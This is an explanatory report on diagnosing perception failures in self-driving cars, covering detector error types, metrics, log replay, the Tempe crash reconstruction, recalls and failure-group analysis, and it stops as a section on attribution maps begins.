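# Debugging perception failures in self-driving cars with explanation tools, and what explanations can show about safety

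## How a self-driving car detects objects, and what counts as a failure

Perception is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns measurements from cameras, laser scanners and radar into a list of the objects around the car, with their positions and movements. Its core is the detector, a trained neural network that outputs a box, a class (car, pedestrian, traffic sign) and a confidence score for each object it finds. Detectors make errors, some of them dangerous, and engineers cannot find the cause by reading the program, because the detector's behaviour comes from training on recorded traffic rather than from hand-written rules. To help, researchers have built explanation tools, which give some account of why a network produced a particular output. How much these tools can help engineers repair a detector, or support an argument that a car is safe, depends on how detection works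 and which errors matter.

### From the sensors to the steering

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. Within perception, following other road users consists of detection, tracking and prediction.

A self-driving car detects objects using data from several kinds of sensor. For *nuScenes*, a well-known public set of driving recordings, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) fitted each of two cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a rotating laser scanner that measures distances. Each camera took 12 frames a second at 1600 by 900 pixels. The lidar turned 20 times a second and returned up to 1.4 million points a second, or at most about 70,000 per turn. Each camera fired as the laser swept across the centre of its view, so the frame and the lidar points showed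 nearly the same instant. The sensors that Waymo (2026) announced for its sixth-generation robotaxis include a 17-megapixel imager, which has about twelve times as many pixels as each *nuScenes* camera.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing between two parked cars 30 metres ahead. The camera shows her outline and the colour of her coat but gives only a rough idea of her distance. Lidar measures the distance to within a few centimetres, but it produces only sparse points, which make it hard to tell a person from a post. Radar measures speed directly and has the longest range of the three, but its returns are even sparser. Engineers combine the sensors partly because they fail in different conditions. For example, Waymo relies on lidar and radar where rain or dirt limits a camera's view.

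The car next has to detect objects in its sensor data. For camera images, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between one-stage and two-stage detectors. One-stage detectors such as YOLO typically divide the image into a grid and predict classes and box coordinates for each cell. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. Two-stage detectors are generally slower and more accurate. A lidar detector also classifies objects and predicts boxes around them, but in three dimensions. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the default lidar detector sorts the points into cells 0.32 metres wide, over a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. According to Autoware's *Perception component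 reference implementation design*, this detector uses a confidence cut-off of 0.35, while one of the camera detectors keeps anything that scores at least 0.2. If the lidar detector gives our pedestrian a score of 0.34, it leaves her out of its output.

Fusion combines information from the different sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their detections. The racing system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses late fusion, and its tracker also corrects for the delay with which detections arrive. Fusion can also happen earlier, inside the network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned component that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects based on all three. With late fusion, an engineer debugging a missed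 pedestrian can check which detector failed, but a jointly trained network has no separate camera result to inspect.

The tracker then links detections over time, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections and publishes its results ten times a second. It keeps tracking an object when one detector misses it, so a miss in a single frame may not affect the driving. Prediction estimates each object's future path, which Autoware does using the lanes of a stored map. Planning then chooses a path for the car. The general pipeline in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) ends with a drive-by-wire system that sends control messages over the car's internal network.

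Errors pass down the same chain. A tracker cannot follow an object that no detector has reported, and a box in the wrong place leads to a wrong velocity and then a wrong predicted path. As a partial safeguard, Autoware also passes the planner the lidar points that rise above the ground, whether or not a detector has put a box around them, so the car may still avoid an object it has not recognised. Some companies, including Wayve and NVIDIA, train a single network to plan a path directly from raw sensor data. Stratil and colleagues point out that such systems lack an explicit list of objects, which is an obvious place to check the software. Waymo has kept explicit objects inside its large learned model partly for that reason.

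### Four ways to be wrong

A detector can fail to report an object that is present (a miss, or false negative) or report one that is not there (a false detection, or false positive). It can also draw a good box around a cyclist but label the cyclist a pedestrian, or label an object correctly but draw its box in the wrong place or at the wrong size.

Evaluators check the position of a predicted box by comparing it with one that a human annotator drew. They usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. The IoU is 5,000 / 15,000 = 0.33, which fails the usual threshold of 0.5. A shift of up to 33 pixels would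 have passed. Under the stricter threshold of 0.7, which is also common, the limit is about 17 pixels.

The same shift reduces overlap more for narrow objects. A pedestrian's box may be only 40 pixels wide, so a 50-pixel shift would leave no overlap. Caesar and colleagues had this problem with pedestrians and bicycles seen from above, so they matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground rather than by their overlap.

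*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, turns these distinctions into exact rules. A box that overlaps an object of another class with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a classification error. A box with the right class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, and a box whose IoU is below 0.1 for every object in the image is a background error. The toolbox has separate categories for boxes with both the wrong class and a poor position, for duplicates, and for objects the detector missed outright. Ordinary scoring counts the displaced box from the example as both a false detection and a miss, because the real object remains without a match. *TIDE* counts it only as a localisation error, so its category for missed objects is narrower. This difference matters for planning, because a car can still slow down for a pedestrian whose box is half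 a metre off. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly observes that in most false detections the algorithm has found a real object but misplaced or mislabelled it.

In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), localisation errors made up about 60% of a Faster R-CNN detector's false detections of people when the confidence cut-off was low enough to allow six false detections per image, and about 40% when it allowed only four per thousand images. Depictions of people and reflections made up a growing share as the cut-off rose, so these are errors that the detector makes with high confidence.

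The confidence score is a poor guide to error. Boxes with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily correct nine times in ten, and Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) caution in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* that low confidence alone does not show that a prediction is wrong. When the detector misses an object completely, it produces no box for that object and therefore no score.

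### What the average hides

Precision and recall summarise a detector's errors over a test set. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of correct detections and FP the number of false ones. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of misses. Raising the confidence cut-off usually improves precision, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

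Average precision covers the whole range of cut-offs. The evaluator sorts all boxes for one class by confidence and recomputes both ratios after each box. Here is an invented test set with four pedestrians and five reported boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
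| 0.5 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.3 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, after a smoothing step that gives each level of recall the highest precision available at that level or beyond. In the pedestrian example, the first half of the recall range has precision 1.00, the next quarter has 0.75, and the last quarter contributes nothing because the detector never found the fourth pedestrian. The result is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes. The details vary between benchmarks. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and nuScenes over four centre distances from half a metre to four metres. *USC* (2022) cites surveys that found more than ten variants, so mAPs from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

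The invented detector scores 0.69 whether the fourth pedestrian is behind a fence 80 metres away or in the car's lane, because the calculation doesn't include where she is, how fast the car is approaching or how badly a collision would hurt her. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) constructed a similar case, in which a car approaches a junction and its perception misses the one vehicle that will hit it, coming from the left. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout. Their safety score, which weights each object by how soon a collision could occur and how severe it would be, falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. They produced the misses with a statistical sensor model, not a trained detector, so the case shows that a good average score can coexist with a fatal miss, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real detectors.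 In most of their scenarios, the two kinds of score rose and fell together.

Poor performance in rare conditions also has little effect on an average. Night scenes make up 11.6% of the annotated frames in nuScenes. If a detector found 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% by night, and pedestrians were spread evenly over the frames, its overall recall would be about 91%.

Which detection errors are tolerable depends on where the car drives. To ensure safety, a detector must find as many of the dangerous objects as possible, even if it also raises some false alarms, according to *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022). A detector that raises few false alarms but misses more dangerous objects might be acceptable on a quiet highway but not in a city, where cars approach from almost any angle. A detection score therefore means little without the system's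 operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system was designed for.

### Why nobody can read the fault in the code

Programmers can debug some perception software in the ordinary way. Autoware has one filter that discards clusters of lidar points outside the mapped lanes, and another that discards clusters that look like raindrops. If either filter discards a cluster that came from a real pedestrian, a programmer can step through the code, find the rule and change it.

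A trained detector has no such rule. Its code specifies layers of multiplication and addition, and the same code could be used to detect cats. It detects pedestrians because of the values of its millions of parameters, which training adjusted step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples. No single parameter stands for "pedestrian" or "partly hidden", and changing one to repair a miss would alter the output on many other images. Wörmann and colleagues call such models black boxes because people cannot easily verify them.

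In this report, an explanation is any visual, numerical or verbal account of why a model gave a particular output. The most common form for images is the attribution map, a heatmap that scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the output. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. An explanation can look sensible without being faithful. For example, a heatmap may highlight a pedestrian even though the detector's output depended mainly on the zebra crossing under her feet.

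### Three uses, three kinds of evidence

An engineer looking for a fault has the recording, the human labels and plenty of time, and can use the explanation as a lead. If it highlights the zebra crossing, the engineer can edit the crossing out of the image and run the detector again, then retrain it on pedestrians in other places and count the misses on fresh recordings. Those experiments provide the evidence, so a wrong lead mainly wastes working time. However, the engineer may not have the recording. A self-driving car can produce 20 to 40 terabytes of sensor data a day, and *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) studies federated learning as an alternative to collecting it all centrally. Each client, which may be a single vehicle, a fleet or a company, trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server.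 The engineer at the server may never see the frame in which the detector failed.

During driving, the car has no labels to check its detections against and very little time. A runtime monitor, which judges whether the perception output can be trusted at that moment, might use an explanation as a warning signal. The monitor should be judged by how many errors it catches on drives not used to design it, how early it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises, not by whether a person finds the explanation informative. Nakaya and colleagues give an idea of what is possible without labels, although their goal was to choose training images, not to warn a car. They used a detector's internal features to estimate which of its boxes were wrong, and this worked better than using its outputs alone in 15 of 16 test conditions. The estimator examines only boxes that the detector has produced,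 so it cannot catch objects the detector missed completely.

Finally, an assessor has to judge the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of the driving it covers has not happened yet. Developers who use explanations as evidence need to test that the explanations are faithful to the model. They also need to give reasons to think that the explained frames represent the operational design domain and are not just the developer's preferred examples. For example, ten faithful heatmaps centred on correctly detected pedestrians are evidence only about those ten frames.

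## Locating the failure before explaining it

An attribution map explains one output of one network, so it helps only once an engineer has reason to think that network was at fault. When a self-driving car hits something, the detector may have missed the object, the tracker may have lost it, or the planner may have braked too late even though the object was in its input the whole time. Engineers therefore begin by finding the stage that failed. If it was the detector, they then ask what type of error it made and under what conditions the error recurs.

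### Replaying the drive

Test cars record their sensor data and often the output of each software stage. In log replay, engineers feed the recorded data through the software again and compare what each stage received with what it produced. They can also replace one stage's output, for example by substituting hand-drawn boxes for the detector's. If the planner still brakes too late with those boxes, retraining the detector will not solve the problem.

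The road users in a recording cannot react to what new software does. Once the new software brakes earlier than the original did, the remaining frames no longer show what the car would have seen. Replaying the recording can therefore show when a new detector would have found a pedestrian, but engineers need a simulation to estimate whether the car would have stopped in time.

A long recording is also hard to search by eye. Wang, Li and colleagues (*When, Where and How does it fail?*, 2023) built a display that shows a detector's internal features beside the car's state, its path and the surrounding scene, so that a developer can move between the moment of failure and the network's features at that moment. They evaluated it with case studies and expert interviews. The experts responded favourably, but interviews cannot establish that developers find more faults with the tool than without it.

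### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. This timeline follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

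| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
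| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

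The software had detected the woman for 5.6 seconds, but it misclassified her, and the class kept changing. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. The woman was walking across the road, but after each change of class the software ignored the earlier positions that would have shown this.

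The braking rules then added further delay. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second because Uber was worried about violent braking for hazards that did not exist. It did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within the limits could then prevent a collision, the car was designed to brake. If not, it was designed to alert the operator and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

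A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds and distances shows how much the lost positions mattered. A car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop if it brakes within Uber's limits. The SUV was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment, the car could have stopped without emergency braking, with about 0.3 seconds to spare.

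The investigators worked from logged data, video and a playback of the sensor recordings that Uber produced at their request. In the forward camera's video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the footage suggested. Uber also ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result is Uber's own account, and it doesn't show which change made the difference, because the new version contained several.

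The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, so Volvo simulated the crash with it on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking logic and not whether the camera and radar would have recognised her in the dark.

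An attribution map for the label "bicycle" might have highlighted the lidar points on the bicycle she was pushing, which would have made the label look reasonable. It could not have shown that the tracker had discarded her earlier positions or that the planner was waiting for one second to pass, because those were design rules that an engineer could find by reading the code and logs.

The NTSB attributed the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, since Uber's design did not account for jaywalking. The NTSB did not specify whether a trained classifier had learned to expect pedestrians only on crosswalks or programmers had written that restriction themselves. A map or another explanation tool might have exposed the restriction if the classifier had learned it, but would not have been necessary if programmers had written it.

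Some researchers have proposed explanations that cover the whole chain instead of one network. In Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, separate monitors check whether the outputs of vision, lidar and planning are reasonable, and another component reconciles their explanations. Her example is a simulation of the Tempe crash in which the vision output is inconsistent but the lidar data strongly support avoiding the object. The logs from the real crash were less helpful, because the labels that kept changing came from the lidar.

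Finding the stage that failed also doesn't establish what caused a crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, since she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

### What recalls reveal about the failed stage

Recall filings contain much less detail than crash investigations. In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator.

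In July 2026 Zoox, which runs a driverless taxi service, recalled the software on 105 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The evidence in the report is the company's own account of how its software behaves. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) connects the recall with a recent letter in which NHTSA appealed to developers. In it, the regulator called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases.

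The phrase "detect and respond" doesn't specify which stage failed. If Zoox's detector had no class for smoke, it produced no smoke score for an attribution map to explain. If the detector had such a class but gave the smoke a low score, a map might show which parts of the image lowered it. If the software detected the smoke but the planner kept the car moving, a map of the detector's output would look normal.

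NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's recall of its fifth-generation driving system over faults in freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* puts the number of vehicles at nearly 4,000. CBT News lists one car that failed to respond to ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, eight more events there on 19 April, and seven cars that drove between traffic cones into construction areas near San Francisco on 18 May. According to its account of the filing, the cars had two distinct faults. Some prioritised avoiding other hazards, and others failed to recognise the construction zone. Replay could separate these cases by showing whether the cones and signs were on the car's list of objects. An attribution map would be worth computing only for the cars that had failed to recognise the zone.

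Regulators often start from incident counts too. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another developer, in May 2026 after 21 reported incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* lists the cause as inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the system may make "with high confidence". This describes the car's movement, which could result from a misplaced bounding box or from a bad plan based on a correctly placed one.

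### Sorting errors by type

Once replay has pointed to the detector, one frame is not enough to decide what to repair. Engineers run the detector over a labelled test set and sort all its errors. TIDE, the error-analysis toolbox, uses six types and has a repair for each:

| Error type | What the detector did | How TIDE repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Placed the box well but chose the wrong class | Corrects the class |
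| Localisation | Chose the right class but placed the box poorly | Moves the box onto the object |
| Classification and localisation | Chose the wrong class and placed the box poorly | Deletes the box |
| Duplicate | Reported an object again that a higher-scoring box had already matched | Deletes the box |
| Background | Reported an object where there was none | Deletes the box |
| Missed object | Produced no box that a change of class or position could turn into a match | Removes the object from the total |

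To measure how much each type matters, the toolbox repairs all errors of that type, leaves the others alone, and recomputes average precision:

ΔAP = AP after the repair − AP before it

Bolya and colleagues did not add boxes for missed objects, because each new box would need a confidence score and any choice of score would affect the result.

In the invented test set with four pedestrians, five boxes and an average precision of 0.69, the two false boxes had scores of 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose both were background errors and the detector missed the fourth pedestrian completely. Deleting the false boxes raises average precision to 0.75, a gain of 0.06, while removing the missed pedestrian from the total raises it to 0.92, a gain of 0.23. Now suppose the box with a score of 0.6 was a badly placed box around the fourth pedestrian. Moving it onto her raises average precision to 1.00, a gain of 0.31.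 Both cases start from the same average precision, but the main improvement would come from finding more pedestrians in the first case and from placing boxes better in the second.

The separate gains do not add up to the whole shortfall. With two background errors and a missed pedestrian, the gains of 0.06 and 0.23 total 0.29, while repairing all three errors together gains 0.31. The gap can be much larger in practice. Mask R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, scored an mAP of 61.7 out of 100 on the COCO benchmark at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The six separate gains were 7.0 for missed objects, 6.2 for localisation, 4.1 for background, 3.3 for classification, 1.2 for combined errors and 0.2 for duplicates. They total 22.0, while the shortfall was 38.3.

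COCO's own analysis tool avoids this gap by repairing one error type after another until the score reaches 100. Bolya and colleagues object that the credit each type gets depends on the order of the repairs. In the invented test set, deleting the false boxes gains 0.06 if done first but 0.08 if done after repairing the missed pedestrian. When they swapped two repairs on real data, background errors appeared far less important.

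The ranking also depends on how strictly the evaluator matches boxes. For the same Mask R-CNN boxes, the gain from repairing localisation rises from 6.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 18.1 at 0.7 and 55.1 at 0.9. A team checking whether its detector places pedestrians accurately enough should therefore choose a threshold based on what the planner needs.

Some apparent detection errors are errors in the labels. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's most confident errors on COCO and attributed 30 of the top 100 localisation errors and 50 of the top 100 background errors to bad annotations. Annotators had drawn boxes too large or left objects unlabelled, and some cases were ambiguous, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person. An engineer who computes heatmaps for such errors will be looking for a detector fault when the detector was right.

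### The same error type can have different causes

It is tempting to read the type as a diagnosis, and to conclude that a localisation error comes from the part of the network that positions boxes. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, tested this by examining the intermediate results of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage RetinaNet. For each object without a correct box in the output, they looked for the step at which the detector had lost it:

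- No candidate region covered the object well enough.
- A candidate covered it, but the step that adjusts the box moved it away.
- The classifier gave a well-placed box the wrong class.
- The classifier took the contents of every well-placed box for background.
- The detector had a correct box and then deleted it as a duplicate.

The last of these happens because detectors produce many overlapping boxes for the same object. A clean-up step keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. If a badly placed box has higher confidence than a well-placed one, this step deletes the well-placed one. TIDE then receives only the badly placed box and records a localisation error, although the detector had also produced a well-placed box.

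On COCO, classifier faults, including badly ranked confidence scores, accounted for 77.5% of the objects that Faster R-CNN failed to detect and 94% of those that RetinaNet failed to detect. The box-adjusting step accounted for 2.5% and 0.1%, respectively. Most of the misses that TIDE classified as localisation errors also came from the classifier, so a team that responded by improving box adjustment would have worked on the wrong part.

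The stage at which the detector failed also affects what an engineer can investigate with an attribution map. If the classifier labeled a pedestrian as background, the detector still had a well-placed internal box for her, and the engineer can ask which parts of the image kept that box's pedestrian score low. The engineer can't do this if no candidate region covered her, because there is no such box to analyze.

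The mix of causes varied with the setting. In a humanoid robot's images of household objects from odd angles, the classifier mostly confused one class with another. In images from robots exploring underground, the classifier mistook 83% to 95% of the undetected objects for background. A diagnosis made on a public benchmark may therefore not hold for a particular fleet. None of the four datasets came from road driving, and Miller and colleagues did not cover newer transformer-based designs, so the percentages should not be applied to current cars.

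### Finding the conditions that errors share

An error type covers thousands of unrelated frames. To repair a detector, engineers need to know where its errors are concentrated, for example among pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars at night. A set of errors that share a describable condition is called a failure group. Once the team finds one, it knows which recordings to collect and which frames are worth explaining.

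If the test set records an attribute such as object size, engineers can compare the error rates for each value. They can also correct only the errors on objects with a given value and see how much mAP rises. Bolya and colleagues did this for two detectors with equal classification and localisation errors on COCO, and found that one was better on medium-sized objects and the other on large ones. For conditions the test set doesn't record, engineers need more data about each scene. *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, notes that Bolya and colleagues' tool, TIDE, is designed to use no properties of the input beyond those used in training.

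Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, carried out a large search of this kind. They ran a camera-only detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar-only detector (TransFusion-L) over the same scenes and recorded, for each labelled object, which of the two had found it. Their database holds about 400,000 objects from three public driving datasets. These are the results for the 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation set, in per cent:

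| | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| 0–10 m away | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
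| 30–50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

Traffic cones were the only listed class that the camera detector alone found more often than the lidar detector alone. Small objects return few laser points, and the camera's advantage was greatest between 10 and 30 metres, where the points have thinned out but the image is still sharp. Cao and colleagues conclude that an object's size, not its distance, decides which sensor detects it, but their figures suggest that distance matters too. Lidar-only detections were about 1.3 times as common as camera-only ones within 10 metres, and five times as common beyond 50 metres.

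The share of objects that neither detector found also depends partly on the matching rule. Cao and colleagues counted a detection only if its IoU with the object, seen from above, was more than 0.3. Small objects miss that threshold more easily, so some of the cones and pedestrians in the last column may have been detected but poorly localised.

To look for groups automatically, Cao and colleagues divided distance and the number of laser points into four ranges each, added the object's class and visibility, and ran a program that searches for combinations that often go with a particular outcome. It returned 247 rules. One is that both detectors tend to miss distant pedestrians with few laser points. This rule covers 3.1% of all objects, or about 5,800, and has a confidence of 0.82, meaning that both detectors missed 82% of the pedestrians who met the condition. Both missed only 31.2% of objects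 overall, so the rule's lift is 0.82 divided by 0.312, or 2.63. These pedestrians were therefore 2.63 times as likely as an average object to go undetected. Nearby cones with very few laser points were 7.79 times as likely as an average object to be detected only by the camera.

They also trained a separate model to predict the outcome from the attributes, and calculated how much each attribute contributed to its predictions. The number of laser points mattered most within 10 metres, the object's class from 10 to 30, the size of its box from 30 to 50, and its distance beyond 50. The ranking for all distances combined did not match the ranking in any of the four zones. But these results explain the separate model, not either detector. They describe where the detectors fail, but cannot show what in an image led the camera detector to miss a particular cyclist.

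A search like this can find only conditions that someone has recorded. Cao and colleagues left out weather and lighting because nuScenes records them for whole scenes and not for single objects, so a search of their database would not have found a group of failures in heavy smoke. Other methods cluster images by the detector's internal features, or cluster errors by their heatmaps, and can reveal conditions that nobody thought to record. A person then has to look at each cluster and work out what its members have in common.

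### Groups that look bad by chance

An engineer who searches many groups for high miss rates can find some by chance. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians whatever the conditions, so that no real failure group exists. An engineer divides 10,000 pedestrians into 500 groups of 20, using combinations of features such as distance, lighting and clothing. The average group has two misses, but by luck alone about 22 groups will have five or more, a miss rate of at least 25%, and the worst will probably have seven or more. If the worst group is "pedestrians in red coats at dusk", with a miss rate of 35%, the engineer can easily think of a reason for it. Heatmaps of the seven misses may well appear to confirm that reason, since any seven images will have something in common.

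One remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a group. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold by the number of groups tested. With 500 groups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, and a group of 20 would need nine misses to be flagged. This removes nearly all the false groups, but it also removes some real ones. If the detector truly missed 35% of the pedestrians in a group, a sample of 20 would include at least nine misses only about a quarter of the time.

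Testing on fresh data avoids much of this loss. The engineer writes down the group's definition, collects new examples that fit it and counts the misses again. Among 200 new pedestrians, the engineer should find about 20 misses if the group looked bad only by luck, and about 70 if its true miss rate is 35%. This difference is easy to recognise because the engineer is now testing one group instead of 500.

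The new examples must come from other drives. If annotators label two frames per second, a single pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds supplies 20 entries, and a detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in many. Splitting those entries between two halves of a dataset would make the group appear confirmed when the evidence comes from one person. If the team then retrains the detector on the confirmed group, it needs another set of drives to measure the improvement.

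Cao and colleagues took several of these precautions. They corrected for multiple comparisons when testing individual attributes, reported effect sizes, and kept all objects from a scene together when splitting the data to train and test their prediction model. That model, trained only on nuScenes, scored about 90% as well on the KITTI and Waymo datasets as models retrained on each of them. In all three datasets, pedestrians were more likely than cars to be found by the camera alone, but the evidence for the peak between 10 and 30 metres comes only from nuScenes.

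The evidence for the 247 rules is weaker. Cao and colleagues accepted a rule if at least five objects supported it and its confidence was at least 0.5. Both detectors missed the same 31% of objects, so about one in six random groups of ten objects would meet that standard for the outcome "neither". Rules near the minimum may therefore reflect chance, but the rule about distant pedestrians does not, because thousands of objects support it. The best rules changed only moderately when Cao and colleagues altered the matching and confidence thresholds, but this check used the same objects, so it could not rule out chance. They did not report testing each rule on new drives.

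They did test the overall pattern once on separate drives. Using only the nuScenes training set, they mapped how reliable each sensor is at different distances, directions and densities of laser points. They then added the map to four existing detectors that combine camera and lidar, and tested them on the validation set. For one detector, BEVFusion, mAP rose from 68.5 to 69.6. The same additional training without the map raised it by only 0.3, and a map filled with random values lowered it by 0.2. For the strongest of the four detectors, the gain was 0.1 and not statistically significant. The broad pattern therefore carries over to new drives and can improve some detectors slightly, but such a small average gain cannot confirm any particular rare group.

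For some groups, fresh examples are hard to find. A fleet may pass thousands of distant pedestrians in a day but very few emergency scenes in heavy smoke, so developers may have to stage such scenes on a test track to find out whether the failure is real.

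## How attribution maps are computed for an object detector

Once engineers have traced a failure to the detector, they can compute an attribution map for it. An attribution method explains one output number at a time, and a detector produces far more of them than an image classifier, so engineers must first choose which one to explain.

### Choosing the number to explain

An image classifier gives each class one score for the whole image, so an engineer who wants to know why it labelled a photo "pedestrian" explains the pedestrian score. A detector scores many candidate boxes in the same image. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 candidates in Faster R-CNN and 163,206 in RetinaNet. Each candidate has four coordinates and a score for every class. Some detectors add an objectness score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. With COCO's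 80 classes, RetinaNet computes about 13.7 million numbers for one image. It then drops boxes below the confidence cut-off and removes duplicates, which leaves a short list of detections.

Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* that an explanation has to cover both what the detector found and where it placed the box. Which of these matters depends on the error. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the engineer can explain the pedestrian score to see what supported the wrong label, or the cyclist score to see what evidence the detector had for the correct one. If the box extends too far to the right, the engineer needs to explain the position of its right edge, because a map of the class score could look normal.

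An attribution map also depends on the form of the output it explains. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) explains the class score before softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. After softmax, the probability of "pedestrian" can rise merely because the evidence for "cyclist" has weakened. *DExT* also converts the detector's box offsets into image coordinates, so that each box map explains the position of an edge the engineer can see.

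There are two main ways to compute the map. White-box methods use the detector's internal values, usually its gradients, which measure how a small change in one number affects another. Black-box methods change the image, run the detector again and compare the outputs, so they also work on a detector whose supplier keeps the internals secret.

### Grad-CAM

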